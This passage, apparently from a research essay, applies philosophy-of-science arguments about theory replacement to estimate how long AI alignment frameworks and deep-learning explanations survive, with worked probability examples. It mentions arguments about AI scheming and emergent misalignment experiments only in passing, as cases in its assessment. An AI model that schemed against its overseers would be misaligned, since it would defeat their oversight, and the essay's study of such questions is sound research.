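The rate might fall as the field matures. We can't tell from the dates, because they include six replacements in 13 theory-years before 2021 and two replacements in only two theory-years after that. If the rate halved from now on, the framework's chance of lasting would rise from 9% to 27%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point against Wray that later theories may be closer to the truth than earlier ones and so less likely to be replaced. General relativity, for example, is less vulnerable than the theory of crystalline spheres was.

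A constant rate also ignores differences between theories. Suppose half of all new theories are fragile, replaced at a rate of 0.5 per year, and half are sturdy, replaced at a rate of 0.05. A new theory then has a 43% chance of lasting five years. One that has already lasted five years has a 71% chance of lasting another five, because most of the fragile ones have been replaced by then.

"Replacement" may also be the wrong word, because many of the explanations in the table are compatible. The pessimistic induction applies only when old and new theories contradict each other, as do the claims that space is filled with an ether and that it is empty. But the optimizer and the parameter space both seem to contribute to simplicity bias, and a compression bound can be valid for a network whose training a kernel describes. In such cases, a challenge shows that an explanation is incomplete, and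 an alignment argument may depend only on the part that is right.

The most serious objection is that Laudan's argument is about successful theories, and most of these explanations were never successful in his sense. A bound that guarantees an error rate below 570% rules nothing out, since error rates can't exceed 100%, so its failure reveals little about the prospects of a theory that makes accurate predictions. The equations for training at the edge of stability have a better claim to success, and they have held up so far. The objection helps a future theory of deep learning more than it helps current alignment frameworks. Arguments about scheming have few confirmed predictions, so it is fair to compare them with the unsuccessful explanations.

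### What should move the estimate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends weighing the general record against the evidence for the particular theory. The rate from that record can serve as a starting point. Suppose a premise starts with a 37% chance of lasting, then passes a test that 80% of lasting premises and 20% of short-lived ones pass. Its chance of lasting rises to 70%.

A test deserves that much weight only if the premise could have failed it, as when its supporters publish a prediction before anyone runs the experiment. The supporters also need to say in advance which part of the theory produces the prediction. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos defend past theories by crediting only the parts responsible for their success, but Kyle Stanford objects that people identify those parts in hindsight, by looking at what survived. An alignment researcher who names the responsible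 part in 2026, before the test, avoids that objection.

A framework that rests on a weak premise should be expected to last longer than one that rests on a strong premise. The general claim that networks are biased toward simplicity, for example, has survived. A framework should also be expected to last longer if researchers can measure its premise directly in the model at issue, as they did in the emergent misalignment experiments by comparing the losses of narrow and broad solutions.

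The estimated lifetime of a framework should be shorter if it rests on a premise that holds exactly only in a limit, and nobody knows how far real networks are from that limit. It should also be shorter if a premise depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in a trained network, such as the number of bits needed to specify a goal. Such a premise may go unrefuted for a long time because no experiment can test it, so those years should not count in its favor. The estimate should be shorter still if the argument uses a result about new data from the training distribution to predict behaviour outside that distribution, because the argument can then fail even if the premise remains true.
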